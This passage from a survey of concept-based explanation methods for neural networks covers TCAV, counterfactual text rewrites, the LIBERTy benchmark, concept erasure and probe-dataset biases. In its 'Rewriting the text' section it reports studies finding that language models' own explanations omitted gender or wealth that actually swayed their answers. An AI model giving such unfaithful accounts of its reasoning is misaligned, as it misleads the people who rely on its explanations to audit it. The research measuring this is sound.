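| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

The estimate from random codes is always within 0.061 of the true effect. The estimate from real pictures is much too low in three of the four rows. With one set of coloured bars, it is 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39. One possible reason is that this method compares a real picture with a generated one, so the classifier may also react to other differences between them, such as blur.

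They also tried the method on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that distinguishes women from men and "blonde hair" as the concept. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training data were blonde, the two estimates were 0.057 and 0.050, compared with 0.152 for ConExp and a TCAV score of 0.755. At 99% and 1%, the estimates rose to 0.585 and 0.513, ConExp to 0.752 and the TCAV score to 1.

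The true effect of blonde hair is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with reference values from StarGAN, another image generator that can change hair colour realistically. The reference values were 0.049 in the first case and 0.523 in the second, both close to the estimates. This is weaker evidence than the test with pasted objects because both generators were trained on photographs. If blonde people in those photographs wear more make-up, both generators may add make-up along with the hair colour, and the estimates and reference values would then be similar but wrong.

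Goyal and colleagues warn of this problem, noting that a generator meant to produce a bicycle may also produce a car. Their tests with known answers made the problem easier for the autoencoder to avoid. The pasted object was correlated with the kind of room, but the autoencoder received the kind of room as an input and could use that label to separate the two. In the hair experiment, make-up has no such label.

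They propose two checks on the generator, which they ran on pictures of coloured digits. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. They measured 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second adds a meaningless concept to a random half of the pictures, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. If either check fails, the estimates are probably wrong. But a generator could pass both checks and still add cars when it adds bicycles.

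### Rewriting the text

Texts are easier to edit than pictures. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The model's explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

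Matton and colleagues built a general test of such explanations on this idea. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or replaced. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. The effect of the concept is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers $P'$ is from the original $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

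For the nurses, this gives 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The result would be 0 if the answers had not changed. Because 50 answers are a small sample, Matton and colleagues estimate the distributions with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset.

The test can reveal influences that a model's own explanations leave out. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answer, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03.

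The result depends on the quality of the edit, though. Matton and colleagues found GPT-4o's edits good in general, but they also give examples of bad ones:

- To remove a patient's gender, GPT-4o changed "a 34-year-old man" to "a 34-year-old" but left "he" and "his" in the rest of the text. The model under test could still see the concept, so its effect would look too small.
- To swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, it also swapped their genders. Any effect of gender would then count as an effect of race.
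- It removed an ultrasound finding of a mass from a question that went on to ask where "this adnexal mass" came from. A changed answer might only show how the model copes with a question that no longer makes sense.

People can write the edits instead. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues published CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one of four concepts at a time. Researchers can use it to compare an explanation method's estimate of a concept's effect with the actual change in a model's output between the original and edited reviews. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a simple matching method. But human edits are expensive, and the editors have to guess what the reviewer would have written.

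### Direct and total effects

Guessing how an input would differ if one concept were changed requires deciding what else would have been different. If a job applicant had been a man instead of a woman, his education might have been different too. Someone editing the application can leave the education as it is or change it to match, and the two edits can give different causal effects of gender on the same model's output.

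Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, simulate job applicants in an invented world where this happens. An applicant's education $E$ runs from 0 (high school) through 1 (bachelor's) and 2 (master's) to 3 (doctorate). It depends on codes for race $R$, age group $A$ and gender $G$ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), and on a random term $\varepsilon$ for everything else about the person:

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon\big)$$

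Suppose a woman's race and age codes add up to 2 and her random term is 0.4. Her value is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If she were a man with the same random term, her value would be 1.6, which rounds to a master's.

One hypothetical hiring model gives each applicant 40 points plus 10 for each level of education. A second does the same but takes 10 points off for men.

| Hiring model | Score as a woman | Score as a man, same education | Score as a man, education changed too | Direct effect | Total effect |
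|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 | +10 |
| Education, minus 10 for men | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 0 |

The direct effect is the change in the score when gender changes and all other concepts stay fixed. It shows whether the model treats two otherwise identical applications differently. The total effect also includes changes in the things gender influences, so it shows how the score would have differed if the applicant had been a man in that world. The first model ignores gender but has a total effect of 10, and the second penalises men but has a total effect of 0.

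Testing whether a model uses a concept requires the direct effect. The total effect also depends on how the concept affects other features in the world, so it can change even when the model stays the same. It is the right measure of how much gender changes the scores overall, both directly and through other features.

The literature uses the same name for both. Goyal and colleagues define CaCE with the other concepts left alone, which makes it a direct effect. Toker and colleagues also write CaCE and use the same $do$ notation, but they let the change spread. In their simulation, gender influences an applicant's quality only through education, yet they calculate a true effect of gender on quality of 0.369. (This figure adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three quality labels.)

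Changing one concept while keeping everything else fixed can also create impossible inputs. Some of the nurses that Toker and colleagues simulate are aged 46 to 55 and have 20 to 25 years of experience. Changing only the age group to 24 to 32 produces a nurse who started work as a child. A model's reaction to that text may be poor evidence of how it uses age in ordinary texts.

### Matching and erasure

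Matching uses real inputs instead of artificial ones. To find the effect of gender on the score of a woman's application, one searches a collection for the most similar applications by men, runs the model on them, and subtracts the woman's score from their average. It is hard to find applications that are similar in every way that matters. In the simulation, the seven concepts other than gender and quality can combine in 1,728 ways, while the explanation methods had about 500 texts to learn from, so many applicants will have no exact counterpart. Matching on labels also doesn't control for unlabeled differences between applications, which can still confound the result.

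Concept erasure edits the activations, as in amnesic probing. Toker and colleagues test a method called LEACE, which uses concept labels to calculate the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. They take the resulting change in the model's output as the concept's effect.

The coloured bars show why this can fail even when the erasure works perfectly. Suppose again that the activations are $(a_1, a_2)$, for orientation and colour, that the output is $a_1$, and that 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars are red. Setting $a_2$ to zero would not be enough, because a linear classifier could still guess the colour from the orientation. To prevent this, LEACE has to change the orientation as well:

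$$(a_1,\ a_2) \rightarrow (a_1 - 0.8\,a_2,\ 0)$$

Erasing colour moves a red horizontal bar from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0) and a green one from (1, −1) to (1.8, 0). The average orientation is now zero for both colours, so no linear classifier can tell them apart. But the output for every red bar has dropped by 0.8, although the network ignores colour. A regression with colour as the only label gives it the same weight, 0.8. For a linear output like this one, erasing the concept reproduces the correlation that the test was supposed to remove. The network also never produces the value 1.8 by itself, so the later layers of a real network might respond to it unpredictably.

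### A benchmark with known answers

To compare these methods, one needs texts for which the right counterfactual is known. Toker and colleagues create them with structural causal models, which are sets of equations like the one for education. They proceed as follows:

1. They calculate the value of each concept from its equation and record the random terms.
2. GPT-4o writes a text that expresses these values. It also receives a persona, such as the applicant's motives and skills, and a template, which in two of the datasets is the outline of a real post or personal statement. They set GPT-4o to give the same text whenever it gets the same instructions.
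3. For the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it with the same random terms, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

In one interview in the data, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also changes the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because the equations include an effect of gender on where a nurse works.

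The three datasets contain texts of about 310 to 350 words. In the first, a model predicts workplace violence (none, verbal or physical) from a nurse's interview with the personnel department. In the second, it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a post on a medical forum. In the third, it rates an applicant from a personal statement. Together the datasets contain 3,247 pairs of a text and its counterfactual. Toker and colleagues explain five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the simulated texts, and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o.

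A concept's effect is a list of the changes in each label's probability. The error distance combines three comparisons between an explanation's list and the true list: whether they point in the same direction, whether they have the same overall size, and how far apart they are. A lower distance is better, and 0 means the two lists match exactly.

Order-faithfulness measures whether an explanation ranks effects correctly, even if their sizes are wrong. Suppose more education changes the probabilities of "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" by (−0.30, +0.10, +0.20), and volunteering changes them by (−0.10, +0.05, +0.05). Subtracting the second effect from the first gives (−0.20, +0.05, +0.15). If an explanation estimates the two effects as (−0.20, −0.10, +0.30) and (−0.10, 0, +0.10), the difference between its estimates is (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20). The signs of the two differences agree for two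 of the three labels, so the score is 0.67. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

The table shows the results for explanations of single texts.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
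| Matching with a general sentence-similarity model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last two methods rank effects no better than guessing. LEACE's row covers less data because Toker and colleagues applied it only where erasing a concept clearly means that a symptom is absent. LEACE also requires access to the model's activations, so they could not apply it to GPT-4o.

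The best method leads partly because of the choice of models to explain. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and one of the five explained models is the same kind of network. For that model it scored 0.16 and 0.88. For GPT-4o it scored 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.68 of matching on concept probabilities.

The eighth method, ConceptShap, uses concept vectors in the style of TCAV and divides the credit for a model's performance among them. It ranks concepts only for a whole dataset. Toker and colleagues list the top three concepts for a few combinations of model and dataset. For DeBERTa on the disease data, light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness had the largest true effects. ConceptShap's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness, while matching with the trained network identified all three correctly.

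### Why written counterfactuals did worse

On CEBaB, counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people wrote CEBaB's reference texts. Both people and language models change as little as possible when they rewrite a review, so their versions agree. Toker and colleagues therefore think CEBaB tested how well a method imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, the reference follows the equations, which the language model (Gemini-1.5-Pro) has never seen. Matching has an advantage here because its candidate texts come from the same simulated world.

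Gemini might be correctly editing one concept, which measures its direct effect, while the benchmark measures the total effect by letting the consequences change too. But two results suggest this is only part of the explanation. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other concept, so their direct and total effects are the same. Yet the written counterfactuals did worst on this dataset, with scores of 0.67 and 0.36. Toker and colleagues also tried different instructions on the job applications. Telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave 0.54 and 0.58, while letting the consequences change gave 0.57 and 0.54. They describe the second instruction as the best and used it in the main comparison, although the first scored slightly better.

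Another possible reason is that the reference texts also differ in their wording. In one pair from the disease data, the only intended change is that the patient no longer feels slightly weak. But GPT-4o rewrote the whole post and added that she finds fulfilment in helping patients and goes on nature walks. The reference effect therefore includes the effect of these additions on the model's output. Toker and colleagues consider it exact because GPT-4o is part of the simulated process. An editor that removed only the weakness would be doing what most people mean by changing one concept, but it would still give a different estimate of the effect.

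Human raters found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the synthetic texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications, and a model can't react to a value that the text does not convey. The texts are also unusually explicit. For example, a nurse in an interview might say that he is male and 43. This probably helps the methods that match on predicted concepts, which may do worse on real texts. Toker and colleagues answer the general worry about synthetic texts by arguing that faithfulness concerns what the model does, so an invented world is good enough to test explanations. That is reasonable, but the methods could still rank differently on real texts.

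They also use the pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to demographic concepts. On the job applications, GPT-4o reacted less than DeBERTa to race (0.417 compared with 0.715), gender (0.208 and 0.432) and age (0.355 and 0.613). They believe this comes from its developer's efforts to reduce bias. But GPT-4o had not trained on the simulated texts, so it could not have learned the invented links between these concepts and the labels. In the workplace violence data, it reacted to race more than any other model did (0.724, where the true effect was 0.484). These are total effects, so an apparent reaction to gender may be a reaction to education.

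### Concepts that stand in for one another

A test can also fail when the edit is flawless. One of the medical questions in Matton and colleagues describes a 19-year-old woman who "is noted to be anorexic" and collapses at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. All three language models tested mentioned the eating disorder in every explanation, but deleting the quoted phrase had an effect of at most 0.04. For one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deleting the statement that she was alert and oriented had an effect of 0.32.

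The low figure for anorexia is surprising. Matton and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the disorder from the rest of the text, where the woman denies being underweight, calls herself "a fatty" and refuses meals. If they are right, the deletion did not really remove the eating disorder, and the models used it both times. They did not test this, but one could do so by deleting all the related statements together, and they propose such joint interventions as future work.

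Testing concepts one at a time can miss those a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "ship" if it detects a harbour or the open sea, and a picture shows both. Removing only the harbour or only the sea doesn't change the label, so the test would give each concept an effect of zero, although the classifier uses nothing else.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, deal with this by looking for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts sufficient to keep the prediction the same, whichever others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction when all other concepts stay. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do. In the ship example, there are two abductive explanations, {harbour} and {sea},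 and one contrastive explanation, {harbour, sea}. Erasing a set changes the prediction only if the set contains at least one concept from every abductive explanation, and one of their search algorithms uses this link to find both kinds of explanation at once.

Canizales and colleagues use captions instead of labelled pictures to represent concepts. They rely on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, which gives a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. For each concept, they average the vectors of several captions that mention it. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's vectors and the activations of the classifier they want to explain, erase concepts, and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. In some cases, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the classifier to label a picture of a ship correctly, and "forest" alone was sufficient for a picture of a deer. A user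 could conclude that the classifier may be relying on the background.

Checking that a set is sufficient would normally mean trying every combination of the other concepts. With 300 concepts and a set of two, that is $2^{298}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming what they call monotonicity, which means that if erasing some concepts leaves the prediction unchanged, restoring one of them will not change it either. They then need only one check, with all the other concepts erased.

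They report experiments that support this assumption for their models, but it fails when concepts count against a class. In the bedroom list, a bed adds 4.2 to the score, a cushion adds 0.4 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. If a score above zero means "bedroom", a picture with all three is classified as a bedroom, with a score of 3.3. With only the cushion left, the score is 0.4, so the cushion passes the short check for sufficiency. But restoring the sofa lowers the score to −0.9, which changes the prediction.

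Testing sets of concepts also produces many more explanations. For satellite pictures of lakes that a network had labelled as pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per picture. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each explanation occurs across many pictures with the same prediction and look at the most frequent ones.

The results also depend on the method used to erase a concept. LEACE was compared with two other methods. The first makes the activations orthogonal to the erased concepts' vectors and preserves the activations' components along all the other listed concepts. With accurate vectors for colour and orientation, this would avoid the error in the bars example, but it protects only concepts on the list. The second, SPLiCE, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones.

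For correctly labelled pictures of cars, the same search found an average of about 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture with the orthogonal method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. In one type of network, SPLiCE often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, because the rewritten activations differed too much from the originals, so Canizales and colleagues stopped using it there. An erasure test therefore needs a run with nothing erased, to show that the procedure itself doesn't change the prediction.

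## How the choice of concepts and examples biases the result

Every method described so far requires someone to choose which concepts to test and which inputs represent them. These choices can change the result even when the model stays the same.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of people by occupation, and a user wants to know whether it is less likely to label a woman "doctor" than a man. In a simplified version, the classifier has two activations. The first, $a_1$, is +1 if the person wears a white coat and −1 if not. The second, $a_2$, is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The score for "doctor" is

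$$h(a_1, a_2) = a_1 - 0.2\,a_2$$

A woman therefore scores 0.4 less than a man in the same clothes. The user doesn't know the formula and tries to find out by testing concepts.

### Choosing the concepts

This user tests "woman" because they suspect a bias. Someone without that suspicion might test "white coat" and "stethoscope", get high scores for both, and conclude that the classifier recognises doctors sensibly. Both users could get correct scores and still reach different conclusions about the classifier.

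The result for "woman" also depends on which other concepts are in the library. Suppose the user fits a regression that predicts the score from concept labels, and 30% of the women and 70% of the men in the photographs wear white coats. If "woman" is the only label, women appear to score 1.2 less than men. In a second collection, where 70% of the women and 50% of the men wear coats, the same regression gives a difference of zero, which hides the bias. If "white coat" is added as a label, the regression correctly finds that women score 0.4 less than men in both collections.

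Someone has to decide which concepts to leave out of an explanation, because people cope badly with long lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people a picture and a list of concepts and asked which of them the picture contained. With 8 concepts on the list, people recognised 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per picture. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Only 6% preferred the longest explanation when offered ones with 4 to 64 concepts.

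Predictive accuracy may not be enough to decide which concepts to use. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that one set of concepts may predict about as well as another and make more sense to the user. It proposes generating several sets and letting an expert choose. The explanation then depends partly on what the expert finds plausible.

### Choosing the examples and counterexamples

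To calculate a TCAV score, the user needs pictures of women and pictures to contrast them with. The table shows four ways to collect them for the simplified classifier. The CAV is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, with the coat component first. (Scaling it to length 1 would not change the sign of the derivative.)

| Concept examples | Counterexamples | CAV | Derivative | TCAV score |
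|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hospitals, 80% in coats | Random people, half of them women, 10% in coats | (1.4, 1) | +1.2 | 1 |
| Women on holiday, none in coats | The same random people | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Women in hospitals, 80% in coats | Men in hospitals, 80% in coats | (0, 2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Women in hospitals, 80% in coats | Men in hospitals, 50% in coats | (0.6, 2) | +0.2 | 1 |

The correct score is 0, since being a woman lowers the classifier's output for "doctor". Comparing women in hospitals with random people gives 1, which wrongly suggests that being a woman raises it. The holiday pictures give the correct score of 0, but half of the derivative comes from the missing coats, so the score would be 0 even if the classifier ignored gender.

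Three of the four tests use the same pictures of women, so changing only the counterexamples can move the score from one extreme to the other. Users can easily overlook this because they tend to put more thought into the pictures that represent the concept. People can also deliberately alter the concept examples to change a score.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the probe dataset affects explanations of a real network. They took one classifier, trained on Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both datasets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. The team made this comparison with three methods: regression on concept labels, Network Dissection and CAVs.

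The regression often gave very different explanations of the same class. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three of the ten classes they chose at random:

| Scene class | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
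| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation might think that the classifier associates cornfields with dogs.

Network Dissection labelled the same 123 neurons with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Some neurons got similar labels from both, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but 60 got very different ones according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

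Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so both labels could be right, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold for both. Network Dissection may itself be part of the reason for the different labels, because it sets each neuron's activation threshold from the pictures in the probe dataset and can only choose among that dataset's labels. If a neuron responds to a shape that pool tables and horses share, its label will depend on which of them the pictures show.

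The third comparison used CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The CAVs separated their concepts well. Given one random picture with the concept and one without, the classifier behind the CAV ranked them correctly 92.0% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept, one from each dataset, pointed in very different directions. Their mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. Either figure corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative (−0.024). Two random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the layer used, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

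The two CAVs need not lead to opposite TCAV scores, because steps in two unrelated directions can both raise a class score. Some of the difference between the CAVs may be noise. Fitting two CAVs to different halves of the same dataset would show how much CAVs vary when the kind of picture stays the same.

### Base rates and the advice to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They fitted the explanations on 60% of each dataset, which comes to about 730 dog pictures from Pascal and about 60 from ADE20k. Because the regression penalises weights, it gives a concept a weight only if doing so improves the predictions enough. A concept that appears in 60 of nearly 12,000 pictures can rarely improve them that much, even if it has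 a strong effect where it appears.

A CAV also depends on what appears alongside the concept in the example images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A CAV for "bed" trained on Pascal may therefore partly encode sleeping animals, and one trained on ADE20k may partly encode lamps and curtains. Each could still separate beds from other things very well within its own dataset.

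Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They replace the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained on the probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer receives the same features as the old one, so if it reproduces them poorly, the probe pictures are probably too different from the training data. The new layer matched 75.7% of the original predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a concept bottleneck model trained on bird pictures, it matched 89.3% on test pictures from the same collection. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model's behaviour an explanation from each dataset can capture.

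The advice makes sense for describing what a classifier does with ordinary inputs, but it can be wrong for testing whether the classifier uses a concept, because a matched dataset also reproduces the correlations in the training data. If few of the women in the training photographs wear white coats, the same will be true in a matched probe dataset, and the CAV for "woman" will point partly away from coats, just as the CAV for red bars pointed partly towards "horizontal". To test the doctor classifier, the user would want photographs with the same framing and picture quality as the training data, but in which equal shares of the women and men wear coats.

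Both kinds of dataset are hard to find. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that few large datasets have concept labels, and that this scarcity has largely determined which datasets researchers use.

### Choosing the layer

The user also has to decide in which layer to fit the CAV. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied how this choice affects TCAV in *Explaining Explainability*. They also studied two other properties of CAVs, entanglement with other concepts and dependence on position. For this they created Elements, a set of artificial pictures containing several small shapes. They control each shape's colour, brightness, size, texture and position, and decide which combinations occur. They therefore know which concepts define each class, but still have to infer how a trained network recognises it.

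Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs, $v_1$ in the first layer and $v_2$ in the second, consistent if a step along either has the same effect for every input:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

A common operation in neural networks, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, shows why this fails. Adding 1 to an activation of −2 doesn't change the result, because both −2 and −1 become 0, but adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the result by 1. No single $v_2$ can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$, which they consider unlikely in a real network. When they searched directly for the best $v_2$ for "striped" in a network trained on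 photographs, some mismatch remained.

TCAV can give opposite results in different layers. In a network trained on Elements, the scores suggested that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the shape CAVs were at least 93% accurate in every layer. In the network trained on photographs, the CAVs for "striped" were over 96% accurate in all the layers tested. The scores in a late layer suggested that stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard", while those in earlier layers suggested that stripes made no difference.

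To find out how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues compared each layer's TCAV score with the average score of random CAVs. Their measure of agreement is 1 if all layers' scores fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. An even split was rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less. They recommend testing several layers, but if the layers disagree, the test does not show which score to trust.

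### Related concepts and position

A CAV is entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples of that concept from counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect in Elements by changing how often red shapes were triangles. When colours and shapes were unrelated, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the CAVs were slightly similar. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, they were almost identical.

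Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles". When colour and shape were unrelated, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because it shows only that the network could recognise the class without red. Red could still have raised the class score a little. Recolouring the triangles would show whether it did.

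Comparing CAVs with each other is a useful check even when the true effects are unknown. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often pointed in partly opposite directions. The user of the doctor classifier can check that "woman" and "man" point away from each other, and that "woman" is not close to "white coat". The CAV fitted with random people as counterexamples, (1.4, 1), has a similarity of 0.81 to a pure coat direction, (1, 0), which would reveal the problem. However, the check only works for concepts that the user thinks to include.

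The position of a concept in the example images affects the CAV because many image networks have a separate set of activations for each region of the picture. A CAV in such a layer also has components for each region. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV will mostly represent stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the CAV's "spatial norms", the lengths of its components in each region. If the norms on the right are near zero, that side of the picture contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

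For example, portraits of women from a search engine may have the face in the centre, while the counterexamples show people anywhere in the picture. The "woman" CAV could then partly represent a centred face. Nicolson and colleagues also use this dependence on position deliberately. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. This showed that the network's response to stripes depended on where they were.

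### A medical case

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They used 12 concepts that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular vascular structures, and three that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

With random pictures as counterexamples, the CAVs for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Nicolson and colleagues therefore tried counterexamples that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the CAVs for opposite concepts became similar. The CAV for regular vascular structures was more similar to the CAV for irregular vascular structures than to any other.

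They think this happened because both concepts shared the same counterexamples. For example, suppose the first activation is 1 if vascular structures are present and 0 if not, and the second is +1 if they are regular and −1 if they are irregular. If the counterexamples have no vascular structures and lie at (0, 0), the two CAVs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If each concept serves as the other's counterexample, the CAVs are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions. Counterexamples without vascular structures add a shared component to both CAVs that represents vascular structures of any kind.

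The TCAV scores nevertheless looked convincing. Irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. The scores were also similar with both kinds of counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, because one separates the concepts poorly and the other doesn't seem to represent them.

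The results for the three irrelevant concepts also depended on the orientation of the example pictures. The CAV for dark borders mostly represented borders at the top of the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the examples, the CAVs for these concepts became more accurate and their TCAV scores were significant in more layers. Even then, the evidence that the network responded to dark corners was weak, and the ruler seemed to push the prediction towards "malignant" in one layer and away from it in another.

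### Knowing when to stop

A user who expected the melanoma network to reason like a dermatologist might have stopped after the first set of scores. A user who is convinced that the doctor classifier disadvantages women may accept a score of 0 for "woman" immediately, but look for better pictures if the score is 1. A user who hopes that the classifier is fair may do the reverse. Neither needs to be dishonest, since replacing poor examples is sensible.

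Trying many versions of the test also makes a false result more likely. Two sources of examples, two sets of counterexamples and five layers make 20 versions. Suppose gender has no effect and each version has an independent 5% chance of a significant result. The chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real versions share pictures, so they aren't independent, and the chance from noise alone would be lower. But a tilted CAV can give a false result far more than 5% of the time. Reporting all 20 versions, or choosing one before seeing any scores, would at least let readers see how the result was selected.

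Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that methods such as TCAV test only the concepts a user asks about. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, each needs human-labelled examples, and people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". This is one of their reasons for extracting concepts automatically. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, add that concept data suggested by people "might even encode confirmation bias", the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports existing beliefs. Neither paper tests its argument.

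The closest experiments study how people read explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that people given identical feature-based explanations confidently drew opposite conclusions. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation and found that people tended to believe a prediction was correct when it came with an explanation, even if the prediction was wrong. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied non-experts exploring concepts, but software had extracted those concepts for them.

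No study found so far has observed people building concept sets and measured whether they favour concepts that fit what they already believe. Confirmation bias in choosing concepts is therefore plausible but not demonstrated. A study could test this by giving two groups the same classifier, telling one group it is probably biased and the other it is probably fair, and comparing the concepts, examples and scores they report.

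### Concept lists written by language models

Many researchers now have a language model write the list of concepts, especially for concept bottleneck models. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. GPT-3 answers three prompts about each class, which cover the class's important features, its broader category and its usual context. Filters then remove entries that are very long, very similar to a class name or nearly identical to another entry.

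This saves work, but people still write the prompts and set the filters. The wording of a prompt can determine whether anyone tests a particular concept. A language model asked for the important features of a doctor would probably list a white coat and a stethoscope, but it might not list "man", even if the classifier relied on gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead prompts for concepts that might influence a "malicious or biased human" doing the task, which seems much more likely to produce "woman".

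Researchers sometimes reuse an existing concept list instead of generating a new one. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) takes its concepts from a list published in 2023 to make its comparison with earlier models fair, but this also carries over any faults in the list.

Several kinds of fault are common:

- Some entries are irrelevant or describe things that a picture can't show. According to Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, such entries can remain after filtering and still affect a model's decisions.
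- Some describe things that could be visible but are missing from the pictures in question. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this to bias in the picture collection, and adds that CLIP can miss other concepts because of biases from its own training. Removing the unused concepts sometimes left a class with none.
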